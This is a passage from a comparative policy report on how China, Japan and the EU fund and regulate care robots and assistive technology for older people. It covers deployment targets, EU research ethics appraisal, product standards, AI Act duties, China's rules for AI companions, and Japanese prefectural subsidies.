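- One, whose father lived in a special nursing home, doubted that staff turnover was a good measure, because a home that needs fewer people after buying robots might see more of them leave. The same member suggested counting the residents each worker looks after, and the officials replied that they already did.
- One asked whether the ministry had considered adoption rates as a goal. The officials explained the one-device rule and acknowledged that they would need targets for each kind of device and service in future. They did not yet have enough information to set them.
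- One pointed out that counting providers hides the number of people affected. Large providers find it easier to buy technology, so a small share of providers might serve a large share of residents.

The panel concluded that the programme was necessary and accepted the ministry's proposal to set separate measures for each part of it. It let the ministry keep counting launched products, but said the final purpose was to relieve staff and improve their workplaces, and the ministry should consider measuring those too. It also asked the ministry to track adoption by type of technology and find out why some types were not spreading. At the same time, it wanted each worker to be able to look after more people, and it wanted the ministry to monitor that change.

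Nobody at the session asked about injuries, consent or safety checks. The review was about whether the programme spent money well, so this is not evidence that the ministry ignored those subjects elsewhere. It does show that even the panel's sceptics were thinking mostly about staff. Acting on their criticism would help the government better judge whether a lifting aid saves a carer's back, but not whether the resident in the sling was frightened or hurt.

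### What providers have bought

A survey for the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, covering September 2025, gives some of the detail the panel wanted. The ministry published the results in slides dated June 2026. The percentages are shares of providers that have each kind of device.

| Type of device | Residential and overnight care | Day care | Home visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any device | about 75% | about 50% | about 40% |
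| Software and systems for records and other care work | 56.4% | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Monitoring devices | 47.2% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 14.7% | 2.2% |
| Intercoms and similar tools for staff | 22.3% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Dementia support | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

These figures come from a questionnaire, while the official indicator comes from wage-supplement claims, so we can't tell from them exactly how close Japan is to 50%. Four years before the deadline, about 90% of special nursing homes already had at least one device, compared with 38.5% of agencies that send carers to people's homes, so the 90% target will be difficult to reach in home care. A bed sensor system can cover a whole floor of a nursing home at night, but there is no obvious equivalent for a carer who visits one house at a time.

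Equipment for care records spread fastest in residential homes, from 10.2% to 56.4% in three years. Some of that increase may be due to wording, because the later survey explicitly mentions care-record software. Monitoring devices rose from 30.0% to 47.2%. Fewer than one in six residential homes have transfer aids, after more than a decade of public funding to develop them.

A small trial offers some clues about the gap, which the survey doesn't explain. Two advice centres, in Ibaraki and Kagawa prefectures, arranged 14 loans of devices to care providers, eight of them for transfer aids that staff don't wear, such as hoists. Seven borrowers concluded that the device would be difficult to adopt. Four of the seven said it didn't suit their residents or building, three said it was hard to master and two said it didn't have the effect they expected (they could give more than one reason). None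 chose price or safety. The trial is too small to show what limits the use of lifting machines nationally, but it suggests that making them cheaper may not be enough on its own to increase adoption.

Dementia-support devices are the rarest type in residential homes, and at most 0.5% of day-care and home-visit providers have them. The ministries added them to the priority list only in 2024, and officials told the June 2025 panel that they had chosen the new areas because suitable products had not yet reached care homes. Group homes for people with dementia are still well on the way to the 90% target, because about 60% of them had at least one device of some kind.

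In an April 2026 paper for a government working group, the ministry expected AI robots to carry meals, record care data and clean rooms by around 2030. Lifting, toileting and bathing would come later. The 90% target falls due in 2029, and the paper's list of unsettled matters included how to classify safety standards for these machines and who is responsible if one injures a resident.

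## What did European funding for assistive technology aim at, and what did its ethics checks cover?

The European Union's main programme for care technology paid groups of companies, universities and user organisations to develop products for older people. It had no deployment target and judged the groups largely by how many products reached the market. Researchers with direct EU grants also had to pass an ethics appraisal, which neither China's pilot notice nor Japan's adoption indicators require.

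The programme began in 2008 as Ambient Assisted Living and later became Active and Assisted Living (AAL). Over 14 calls for proposals, it supported more than 300 cross-border projects with about €1 billion of public and private money, according to the AAL Programme's *AAL Legacy*. About 40% of the projects built monitoring and alert systems.

The European Commission's *Final evaluation of the Active and Assisted Living Research and Development Programme* (2022) breaks down the €308 million for the second phase, from 2014 to 2021. The Commission committed €108.6 million and the participating states €121.5 million. The private share, an estimated €77.7 million, came from the companies and institutes doing the work. National agencies paid their own applicants under national rules. The Commission only observed the meetings of the association that ran the programme, but it could veto the yearly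 work plan.

AAL projects were supposed to be two or three years from the market. The EU's general research programmes, the Seventh Framework Programme and then Horizon 2020, paid for longer-term work and for many of the robots. For 2014, Horizon 2020 budgeted €549.3 million for calls on personalised health and care, which included two topics on robotics, and the EU planned to give AAL €25 million.

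### Products on the market and two more years of health

The countries that founded AAL's second phase agreed on three objectives. The first was to make more digital products available, so as to improve the lives of older people and their carers and keep care systems affordable. The others were to build up applied research across Europe and to attract private investment.

The numerical target for these objectives, which the Commission proposed in 2013, was that 25% of running projects should reach the market by 2020. A project counted if it launched one product, or one component of a product, however few people used it. Unlike a company in China's pilot, a project team that lost faith in its device could drop it without breaking a pledge. But like the Japanese start-up office's count of launches, the target did not measure whether a product helped anyone.

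The EU also had a numerical health goal. The European Innovation Partnership on Active and Healthy Ageing, which the Commission set up to bring governments, companies and care providers together, aimed to give the average European two more healthy life years by 2020. Healthy life years are the years a person can expect to live without long-term limits on everyday activities. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the figure at 64.0 years from birth in 2020. The figure relies on surveys in which people judge their own limitations, and some countries changed their surveys during the decade, so the trend since 2010 is hard to interpret. Even a clear rise would not have shown whether sensors or robots contributed to it, because the average covers the whole population and depends on many other factors, such as smoking and surgery. No single project could therefore be held to the health goal,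 although launches could be counted.

AAL's managers later described their early approach as "technology-push". In the AAL Programme's *Evolution of the programme and business aspects*, they explain that the first calls asked for narrowly defined technologies and measured success mainly by whether projects delivered prototypes. The resulting products dealt with isolated parts of older people's lives and were unlikely to sell once the grant ran out. After 2013 the programme built its calls around problems, such as living well with dementia, and gave much more weight to business plans, regulatory planning and work with users.

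User organisations' share of project participants rose from 18% in the first phase to 26% in the second. But a 2017 evaluation found that many were associations or charities standing in for older people, and about a fifth of those in the second phase were foundations.

### What the ethics appraisal asks

Under Horizon 2020, applicants had to state on an ethics checklist in their application whether their research involved human participants, vulnerable people, adults unable to consent, personal data or the tracking of participants. They also had to explain how they would handle each issue that applied. Independent ethics experts then screened the proposals that had scored well enough for funding and referred the most serious or complex cases for a fuller assessment.

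The experts could clear a project, clear it with conditions, or refuse clearance. Their conditions became part of the grant agreement, so a consortium that ignored them breached its contract. The Commission could order further checks while the project ran, and could suspend or end the grant. Before starting work with participants, the researchers also needed any approvals required by national law, usually from a local ethics committee.

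If a study included people with dementia, reviewers would expect the applicants to justify involving people who could not consent. They would ask who would judge whether a participant could consent, who could agree on her behalf, and what would happen if she objected. Research with direct EU grants therefore did undergo ethics review, and that review was also a safety check that projects had to pass.

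Like any research ethics review, the appraisal covers only the study. Its conditions are part of the grant agreement, so they do not bind anyone who later buys the technology.

AAL projects got their money through national agencies, so national rules mattered more. The programme scored proposals partly on ethical compliance and gave applicants guidance on ethics and privacy. The AAL Programme's *Lessons learned and recommendations* reports that in severe cases, projects lost 12 to 18 months because an ethics board froze recruitment or a product turned out to count as a medical device. It presents these delays as avoidable with better preparation. The recruitment freezes are also evidence that some boards used their power to stop a study, although the page does not describe their concerns.

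These findings come from a study by the consultancy IDEA Consult for the association that ran AAL. The consultants used large language models to analyse more than 30,000 programme documents and had experts check the results, but warned that some AI errors might remain. The study is therefore more reliable on which problems were common than on exact percentages.

### What the evaluators measured

*Interim Evaluation of the Ambient Assisted Living Joint Programme* (Kuneva, Dózsa and colleagues, 2010) is the report of an independent panel appointed by the Commission and chaired by Meglena Kuneva, a former European commissioner for consumer protection. The panel interviewed about 40 people and received 39 submissions to a public consultation. It could say little about results because the first projects were less than two years old. It found good progress and wanted the programme to continue,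 but one interviewee described the field as a "market of pilots".

The panel listed ethics among the "key barriers to exploitation", alongside technical standards, finance and user acceptance, which treats it as an obstacle to sales. However, Kuneva wrote in the foreword that Europe would not get a real market "by imposing technologies upon reluctant and unaware users". The panel's main recommendation on progress was to involve users and service providers better and develop the technology in real-life situations.

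The Commission hired the consultancies Prognos and PPMI for the 2022 final evaluation, and they drew on surveys, two case studies and about 30 interviews. The Commission concluded that AAL had achieved its main goals. Most of its evidence on impact came from a 2021 study that IDEA Consult did for the programme, which covered 38 of the 151 second-phase projects. Of those 38, 23 (61%) had launched at least one product or component.

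The European Commission's staff compared this 61% with the 25% target and judged that AAL had exceeded it. But the target applied to all running projects, whereas the 61% came from 38 projects that had finished by the end of 2019. Earlier surveys, which included first-phase projects, found launches in 24 of 85 projects, or 28%. The programme may well have met its target, but by a much smaller margin than a 61% launch rate would mean.

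There was less evidence on older people's lives. The 2021 study's questions about quality of life went only to project participants who had a full product on the market, and 13 answered. Nine agreed that their products helped older people to live independently at home, and eight agreed that carers felt less burdened. Five of 12 agreed that older people felt less dependent on others for daily tasks. The respondents had built the products and were trying to sell them. The Commission's staff acknowledged that it was difficult to reach a judgement from so few answers, but wrote that the findings "confirm the potential" of the products.

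They also seem to have misread one result, writing that 91% of the *older people* who responded thought AAL had raised awareness of the needs of their age group. The AAL Programme's *Final impact report and assessment* (2026) gives the same figure for 2021, but as the share of *respondents* who thought AAL raised awareness *among* older people. The report's version is much more likely to be right, since the 2021 survey went to organisations in the projects.

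The programme repeated its survey in 2023, when the coordinators of 25 finished projects answered for their own projects (AAL Programme, *Fourth AAL Impact Assessment has been published*). Among coordinators with a product on the market, 67% reported that users stayed in better mental condition. The share who thought their product relieved carers fell from 62% in 2021 to 22%, and the share who thought it made care visits more relevant fell from 69% to 11% (AAL Programme, *AAL impact assessment*). All the 2023 percentages are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that only nine coordinators, or perhaps 18, answered these questions. If there were nine, 67% is six people, and the fall from 62% to 22% is from eight of 13 to two of nine. These numbers are too small to show whether the products got worse or the coordinators became more candid.

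The 2026 assessment is the fifth in the programme's series. It covers the last funding phase, from 2018 to 2021, and draws on information from 52 projects, 89 survey responses and 15 case studies. The programme published the case studies as "success stories", so they are evidence of how products succeed, but not of how often.

The headline figure in the AAL Programme's *AAL Impact Assessment 2026* (2026) is doubtful. The announcement reports that AAL products reached an estimated 23,550 users, a "dramatic increase" from 4,268 in 2023 and 1,855 in 2021. The two earlier figures were averages per product. If 23,550 is a total, it can't be compared with them, and if it is another average, the announcement describes it wrongly. It also reports about 250 paying customers, two thirds of them care organisations. The average per product was 771 in the 2021 survey and 238 in the 2023 survey, a fall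 the programme attributed to the larger share of care organisations, each of which can serve many residents.

All these surveys are further limited because only half of the finished projects completed the follow-up, and a team whose product failed has less reason to answer than one still selling. The consultants also found that fewer than a quarter of the products on the market earned substantial revenue, and that many of the small companies that grew out of projects closed within three years. They noted that programmes of this kind often under-represent the frailest people. Even a study that treats its participants very well can therefore reveal little about residents with advanced dementia.

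### GiraffPlus

The Commission publicised GiraffPlus, a home-monitoring system with a robot, as an example of what its funding could achieve. The robot, Giraff, was a screen and camera on a wheeled stand. A relative or nurse could steer it around the home over the internet and talk to the person who lived there. Sensors measured blood pressure and detected when someone moved, fell or was sitting in a chair. Software then worked out what the person was doing, such as going to bed, and could raise an alarm.

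Örebro University in Sweden coordinated the project, which ran from 2012 to 2014 under the Seventh Framework Programme. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, records the plan to test the system in at least 15 homes in Sweden, Italy and Spain. Like the Chinese target, this is a minimum, but the researchers chose it to evaluate the system, and it is less than a tenth of the Chinese minimum for a home product.

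In May 2014 the Commission issued a press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Robin the robot helps take care of 94 year old Italian Grandma* (2014). According to the release, the EU had invested €3 million, commercial production was expected by the end of 2015, and the EU market for assistive robots and devices was forecast to reach €13 billion by 2016. When the release was issued, six homes had tried the system and the researchers were still evaluating it. The release first gives the market forecast without a source, then later attributes it to Stephen Von Rump, chief executive of Giraff Technologies, which made the robot.

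Von Rump (2014), in *GiraffPlus Business Plan*, the project's final plan for selling the system, set out a calculation with almost the same result:

- In the United States, about 656,000 people a year moved through nursing homes. If each of them first subscribed to GiraffPlus for a year at $250 a month, they would pay about $2 billion.
- Von Rump estimated that 3.4 million older Europeans lived in institutions, compared with 1.5 million Americans. Scaling up by that ratio and converting to euros gives €3.85 billion.
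- A similar American estimate for avoidable returns to hospital, scaled up by population, gave another €10 billion.

The total is €13.85 billion, so the press release probably used an earlier version of this calculation. It is what customers would spend if everyone in the target groups subscribed. Von Rump's own sales plan projected only 14,419 installations in Europe and North America by 2018 and revenue of €29.2 million that year, about 0.2% of the supposed European market alone.

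By the end of the project, the researchers had evaluated the system in 15 homes. Users did not find it intrusive, and there were "slight positive changes" in their fear of falling and their feeling of safety. This was a reasonable result for a small trial, but it was not evidence that the system kept people out of nursing homes or hospitals, which the market estimate assumed.

Von Rump planned to start selling in the United States, because European care providers were slow to adopt such systems and there were almost no European investors. Giraff Technologies had six employees and had placed nearly 140 robots in Europe and Australia. Those robots had come out of ExCITE, an earlier AAL project, not GiraffPlus.

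The Swedish company Camanio Care bought the Giraff robot and put it back on sale in 2017. Its *Now we introduce Giraff* describes the screen on wheels and its video calls, without the sensor network that GiraffPlus had added. Hörby was the first Swedish municipality to buy the robot from Camanio Care, which later announced sales to Kalix and Lidingö, where it would save carers long journeys. Camanio Care changed its name to Unwrap Finance in July 2020, and its shares left the stock exchange that August, according to the Swedish tax agency's record *Unwrap Finance AB*. GiraffPlus therefore led to a few municipal purchases of a robot that already existed, several years later than the Commission had expected.

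### When a municipality or family buys the device

The ethics appraisal of GiraffPlus covered the research participants in the 15 homes, but not people who got a Giraff from Hörby as clients of the municipality. Other rules still applied to those clients' devices and data. Von Rump's plan lists the CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements), medical certification for some of the body sensors, and data protection. Medical device law and, more recently, the EU's AI Act add checks for some products.

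These rules don't determine whether a particular woman wants her son to be able to drive a robot with a camera into her bedroom, at what hours, or whether she can switch it off. In a municipality, care staff make that decision, and they may have good procedures or none. Families are harder to oversee. Von Rump expected them to be the first customers in Spain, Portugal and Italy, where they bear much of the cost of care. The relative who pays for the robot may also be the one watching through it, and no committee checks whether the older person agreed.

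A buyer also depends on the supplier staying in business. The AAL study found that products without a support structure or service contract fell out of use within 18 months of the grant ending. A municipality can write repairs and replacement into its contract, while a family may have little more than a warranty from a company with six employees.

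## Which safety and ethics checks apply before a device reaches an older person?

When a care home, a municipality or a relative gives an older person a device, usually no ethics committee reviews the decision. The other checks that apply depend on the country, what the device does and, surprisingly often, how its manufacturer describes it.

Three devices illustrate the differences. A robot lifts a resident from her bed into a wheelchair. A bed sensor with a camera alerts night staff when she sits up or falls. A talking companion device keeps a record of earlier conversations and responds to her mood.

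### What the robot standards cover

A product standard is an agreed set of requirements and tests for a type of product. Compliance is mostly voluntary, but regulators and buyers often accept it as evidence that a product is safe. The main standard for care robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in February 2014. It covers robots that do household tasks, support a person's body or carry people.

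ISO 13482 lists hazards that a manufacturer has to look for, including battery faults, sharp edges, noise, crushing, a robot that tips over or loses its way, and a wrong decision by the robot's software. The manufacturer must first try to design the danger out, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings only for what remains. The standard covers most of the ways a lifting robot could injure a resident.

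The second edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* has reached its final draft and will replace the 2014 edition, which stays current until then, according to ISO's catalogue entry. The new edition covers service robots in general and sets conditions for physical contact between people and robots, but it excludes medical uses. A 2024 draft also had no requirements for transporting people, according to iTeh's catalogue entry, *Robotics*. If the final text keeps that exclusion, manufacturers will have to decide whether carrying a resident two metres from bed to chair counts as transport.

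IEC 63310, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2025, instead sets performance criteria for robots that help people live independently in connected homes. Buyers can use it to compare how well robots do their jobs. Chinese experts led the drafting, and the standard came out a few months before China's pilot notice.

Neither standard covers the main risks of a talking companion. A companion could pass every test for batteries and sharp edges and still convince a widow with dementia that it is her dead husband. The standards don't limit emotional attachment or how far a machine may replace visits from people, and they don't specify who may watch a bedroom camera. A standards body can address such harms even though they are hard to measure. The British guide BS 8611, first published in 2016, recommends that designers assess deception, attachment and loss of privacy,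 but it is only guidance, so manufacturers can't be certified against it.

### The lifting robot

In the EU, a lifting robot is usually a medical device, because its purpose is to compensate for a disability. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices by risk. A hoist normally belongs to the lowest class, in which manufacturers assess their own products and declare them compliant. Higher classes need approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products.

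The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires providers of *high-risk* systems to manage risks, check the data they use, keep logs and make sure that people can oversee the systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, confirms that AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. These requirements therefore don't apply to the software that steers a lifting robot in the lowest device class, regardless of how much force its arms can exert.

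The outcome is similar if the manufacturer sells the robot as ordinary machinery. The amendment exempted machinery from most of the high-risk duties so that companies would not have to satisfy two laws at once. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules, according to the law firm Cooley.

For lifting robots, Japan put safety standards on crushing and tipping before the sales drive, as officials had intended. The safety project that a government agency planned in 2009 contributed to ISO 13482, which was published a year before the robot strategy and the first national funding for purchases.

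But the standard was not a condition for every subsidy. The Association for Technical Aids, a foundation that runs care-robot programmes for the health ministry, published a survey of all 47 prefectures in its 2022 programme document, *福祉用具・介護ロボット実用化支援事業の実施について*. Of the 33 prefectures that gave a reason for rejecting applications, 22 said the device did not meet the technical definition of a robot. The others gave reasons such as tight budgets and earlier subsidies, and none of the 33 mentioned safety.

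Japan did not have a national panel to select products for subsidy until January 2025. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare says the panel was needed because care homes did not know what to buy and prefectures could not quickly tell which products were eligible. Prefectures may still decide for themselves whether to subsidize products outside the panel's catalogue.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

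The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that recognises emotions, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The EU postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing products were late. This is a fair reason, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement when nobody has agreed how to test it. But companies can still sell the products before the duties apply.

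The effects will last beyond 2028. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Models meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private care home that installs sensors in 2027 could therefore have equipment that never has to meet the duties, and a government deployment target for that year would encourage such early installation.

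### The bed sensor with a camera

The manufacturer's stated purpose matters even more for a sensor. If a company sells it to monitor breathing or pulse for signs of illness, EU law treats it as a medical device that normally needs a notified body's approval. Similar hardware sold only to alert staff when a resident leaves her bed may not count as a medical device.

The 2026 amendment gives more weight to a system's stated purpose. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Functions that only provide convenience, efficiency or help for users don't count. A sensor could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. A care home that halves its night rounds after installing sensors depends on them for safety, even if the manufacturer markets them only as a planning aid for staff. The manufacturer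 may not know that the home has cut its rounds.

Privacy law deals more closely with how people use the device. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, a care home that monitors vulnerable residents on a large scale must first assess the risks to them, and must consult the data protection authority only if a high risk remains. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also requires an assessment before anyone processes sensitive data, and separate consent if consent is the legal basis. It specifies who consents for a child under 14, but has no matching procedure for an adult with dementia. In both places, the organisation that wants to use the device does the assessment.

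### The talking companion

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability and materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would probably cover an AI companion that flatters a confused man into handing over his savings, but it would be much harder to apply to one that makes his daughter feel she can visit less often. No regulator has to examine the companion before it goes on sale, so enforcement depends on somebody noticing the harm.

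The act protects care home staff from emotion recognition more strictly than it protects residents. A home may not use cameras to infer its staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It may use them on residents, but the system then counts as high-risk. The robot in Hefei that reports on older people's mental state from their faces would probably count as high-risk in the EU. From December 2027, a home that provides public services will have to assess the effects on residents' fundamental rights before using such a system. This duty is one of the closest things in EU law to a review of use, and it is among those the EU postponed.

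China has written rules specifically for companions. Five agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The details here come from a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). The rules cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They encourage companies to expand into companionship for older people, and also restrict what the companies may do:

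- Providers may not make it their goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or encourage addiction.
- They may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.
- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must collect an emergency contact, and call it if a user is in danger of suicide or serious financial loss.
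- They must carry out a safety assessment when they launch a service and send the report to the provincial authorities.

These rules address loss of human contact more directly than the EU's or Japan's. But they bind the company that provides the service, so a care home could still use a companion as a reason to cut staff visits. Reminders also have limited value for someone who forgets them within minutes.

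The launch assessment is weaker than a licence because the provider assesses itself and the rules do not require it to wait for officials to respond before launching. Officials review the reports yearly, however, and can order a new assessment. App stores must refuse services that break the rules, which is a real barrier for phone apps but perhaps not for physical robots. The fine for a violation that harms someone's life or health is at most 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 US dollars), unless another law sets a higher fine.

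The December 2025 draft of the rules, which 环球网 reprinted, would have banned companies from imitating an older user's relatives, but the final rules ban virtual relatives only for minors. For older users, providers must give guidance, warn clearly of risks and answer requests for help. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 criticise the rules for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion. They want regulators to require risk tests before launch and to consider a user's mental condition as well. Considering mental condition would make sense for dementia, since a healthy 75-year-old may need less protection than a 58-year-old whose memory is failing.

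Japan has no comparable rules for companions. Its 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but does not provide for fines. Communication devices are on the official list of care technology, so a care home can apply for a subsidy to buy one.

### When a trial needs an ethics committee

The Chinese pilot notice does not require ethics review, but national law already required it in some cases. In 2023, the science ministry and other departments issued general measures on science and technology ethics review, which took effect that December, about 18 months before the notice. The measures require review of research that tests, surveys or observes people or uses their personal data. The review committee must have at least seven members, including someone from outside the institution, and must check informed consent and the protection of vulnerable participants.

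The ministries could have settled whether a pilot project counts as such research by asking each applicant for a committee's decision.

The 2023 system relies mainly on institutions reviewing their own work (Geopolitechs, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). Ten government departments then published separate measures for AI on 2 April 2026, with immediate effect, according to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. A company can use its own committee or hire an outside service centre.

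Some projects also need a second opinion from experts appointed by the authorities. Two of the types listed by the trade newspaper China Electronics News could apply to care robots: systems that merge person and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and highly autonomous decision systems used where people's safety is at risk. The experts have 30 days to answer. The company's committee or service centre makes the final decision after considering their opinion, and normally checks the project again at least every six months.

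These measures came seven months after the ministries chose the 32 robot projects. In May 2026, the industry ministry began a pilot of AI ethics review, starting in provinces with national zones for AI innovation (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)). Companies were already due to place robots in homes while officials were still working out how to review AI projects.

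Japan's programme for testing new devices had stricter entry conditions. In its 2022 call, the Association for Technical Aids offered to match manufacturers with care homes for trials of one to six months. Manufacturers had to submit a risk assessment, users had to consent, and any demonstration experiment had to go through ethics review. The association also excluded devices that might restrict older people's freedom of movement. But it planned only about ten of these trials that year, and the trial conditions did not apply to robot purchases, for which prefectures had approved 2,596 plans in the 2021 financial year.

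In addition to the ethics appraisal for funded research, the EU has a newer check on testing AI. The AI Act allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, provided they have informed consent, a plan that the authorities have approved (in some countries, silence for 30 days counts as approval) and suitable protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The 2026 amendment extends this route to AI in medical devices and lets member states create similar schemes for machinery. A company with a high-risk product could use this route for a Chinese-style trial, but would have to submit its plan to the authorities first.

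### Who hears about accidents

Japan began collecting safe-use information on care robots and other equipment only after the government had been helping to pay for robots for about seven years. The association's 2022 document marks this work as new. The plan was to collect reports of accidents and near misses, analyse whether the person, the device or the surroundings contributed, and publish examples that care homes could learn from. The idea came from a 2021 review of care payments, which recommended finding out what accident information municipalities were collecting.

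Manufacturers already had to report serious product accidents before 2022, and the Consumer Affairs Agency publishes them twice a week. The new project added near misses, such as a sling that slipped before the resident left the bed. Care homes report to it voluntarily, so the examples can show how a device fails but not how often.

EU manufacturers must report a serious incident with a medical device within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies. This requirement does not cover a sensor sold without a medical purpose, even if it misses a fall. In China, the pilot's incident reports cover only the participating companies.

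### The checks side by side

| Device | Place | Before use | Who checks | After use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting robot | EU | Medical device or machinery assessment | Usually the manufacturer; a notified body for higher-risk products | Manufacturer reports serious incidents |
| Lifting robot | Japan | Electrical safety rules; product review for the subsidy catalogue | Manufacturer; expert panel or prefecture | Serious accidents reported by law, near misses voluntarily |
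| Lifting robot | China | Compulsory certificates; a safety plan in the pilot | Testing bodies; the ministries' experts | Company incident reports in the pilot |
| Bed sensor with camera | EU | Medical device assessment if it has a medical purpose; privacy assessment | Manufacturer or notified body; care home | Incident reports if medical; privacy complaints |
| Bed sensor with camera | Japan | Product review for the subsidy catalogue | Expert panel or prefecture | The home's safety committee; voluntary near-miss reports |
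| Bed sensor with camera | China | Certificates; privacy assessment | Testing bodies; the company or home that handles the data | Company incident reports in the pilot |
| Talking companion | EU | Notice that it is an AI; more duties from December 2027 if it recognises emotions | Provider; care home | Fines if it exploits vulnerability |
| Talking companion | Japan | No specific check beyond the subsidy catalogue | Expert panel or prefecture | Government may investigate and advise |
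| Talking companion | China | Safety assessment and internal ethics review | Provider, which reports to the province | Yearly review of reports; fines |

### Which checks came before the targets?

China, Japan and the EU all had some safety or ethics checks in place. China had a privacy law and general ethics measures before its robot notice of May 2025. Japan helped to create a mechanical safety standard before its 2015 strategy, and had ethics review for some trials before it set the 90% target in December 2023. The EU had no deployment target, but had product law and research ethics appraisal throughout.

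The checks that came late mostly concern using the device after purchase. Japan started collecting reports of near misses years after the first subsidies, began phasing in compulsory safety committees for residential homes in 2024, and set up its product panel in 2025. China's rules for AI ethics review and AI companions came almost a year after the robot pilot began. The EU banned exploitation of vulnerable people before it required anyone to check high-risk systems for such exploitation.

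None of the rules described here requires an independent person to decide whether a particular device should be used on a resident who cannot consent. Such a requirement is possible, since Germany requires a court's approval before a care home regularly uses a device such as a bed rail to restrict the liberty of a resident who can't consent. A sensor that only sounds an alarm usually needs no such approval, even if it monitors the resident all night.

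## How do subsidies and payment rules shape what care providers buy?

The Japanese government fixes the fees for care, so a home that buys a lifting machine can't simply charge more for lifting. The health ministry (厚生労働省) lists this among the obstacles to using robots in care. Subsidies lower the price of a device, while extra fees and looser staffing rules reward a home for using it. The conditions attached to both favour some devices over others.

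### What a home pays

Japan's prefectures run two national subsidy schemes. The newer one has ¥22 billion (about 140 million US dollars) from the supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year, some of it for advice and for cooperation between small providers. The scheme covers four fifths of a device's price, up from three quarters a year earlier. For a device that costs ¥1 million, the national government pays ¥640,000, the prefecture ¥160,000 and the home ¥200,000. The ministry concentrates this money on monitoring devices, intercoms and software for care records because it considers their time savings proven.

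The regular scheme pays at least half the price, up to ¥1 million for a lifting or bathing aid and ¥300,000 for most other devices. The rate rises to at least three quarters if the home also makes a plan to protect the quality of care, promises to pass financial gains on to staff as wages, and makes its staffing more efficient. A home could presumably make its staffing more efficient without employing fewer carers, by giving cleaning and meal delivery to assistants.

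Subsidy caps can matter more than the subsidy rate. In a worked example for the 2024 financial year, Chiba prefecture describes a nursing home for 50 residents that buys 20 mobility aids at ¥600,000 each. The three-quarters rate would give the home ¥450,000 per device, but the cap is ¥300,000, so it receives ¥6 million towards a bill of ¥12 million. In Chiba's other examples, for a home with 100 residents, the subsidy comes much closer to three quarters of the price.

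| Purchase | Price | Subsidy | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mobility aids | ¥12 million | ¥6 million | 50% |
| 50 monitoring devices and a wireless network | ¥14 million | ¥10 million | 71% |
| 5 bathing aids and record software | ¥6.08 million | ¥4.56 million | 75% |

The caps also make the staffing condition matter less for expensive devices. Half of ¥600,000 is ¥300,000, so a home that buys these mobility aids receives the same sum at either rate and gets no extra subsidy for making its staffing more efficient. For the 50 monitoring devices, at ¥200,000 each, the home would get ¥5 million at the lower rate and ¥7.4 million at the higher one, which is Chiba's overall ceiling. The condition therefore gives homes the strongest incentive when they buy cheap sensors, which are also the devices they are most likely to use in place of night rounds.

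Chiba also changed how many devices a home could claim for. In 2023 it paid half the price of each device, for up to 20% of the home's capacity. The 50-resident home would have received ¥300,000 for each of 10 devices, or ¥3 million in all. In 2024 Chiba raised the rate to three quarters and the limit to 50% of capacity. The home's subsidy would have doubled, entirely because of the higher limit.

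Subsidies for care devices differ widely between prefectures. Gunma limits the number of devices a home can claim for to 20% of its resident capacity, and Tochigi to 10%, according to the Association for Technical Aids' July 2025 list of prefectural schemes. A home for 50 residents could thus claim for ten devices in Gunma and five in Tochigi. Tokyo pays seven eighths of the price of some lifting and bathing aids, up to a limit, if the home's staff attend a seminar and help with open days for other providers.

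Fukushima has a separate subsidy for care robots made in the prefecture, which paid for 22 devices in the 2024 financial year. The prefecture chooses the eligible products by public call. The small scheme serves local manufacturers as well as care homes. A home cannot use it to buy a hoist made in Osaka, even if that hoist would suit it better.

Prefectural budgets vary even more than rules. 全老健's *令和６年度都道府県予算案における「令和６年度介護ロボット・ICT導入支援事業」計上済額* (2025), a survey by the national association of geriatric health facilities, found that prefectures had set aside ¥15.2 billion for care robots and digital systems by April 2024, including ¥2.1 billion in Tokyo and ¥33 million in Okayama. Tokyo has about eight times as many people as Okayama, but its budget was more than 60 times as large, so a home's chance of a subsidy depends heavily on its prefecture.

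### How a product gets into the catalogue

A manufacturer or importer applies to list its product in the national catalogue, which prefectures use to decide what to subsidise. It pays ¥11,000 to register the company for a year and ¥6,600 for each product, so the fees are unlikely to keep a small firm out. An expert panel then decides whether the product fits one of the government's categories of care technology.

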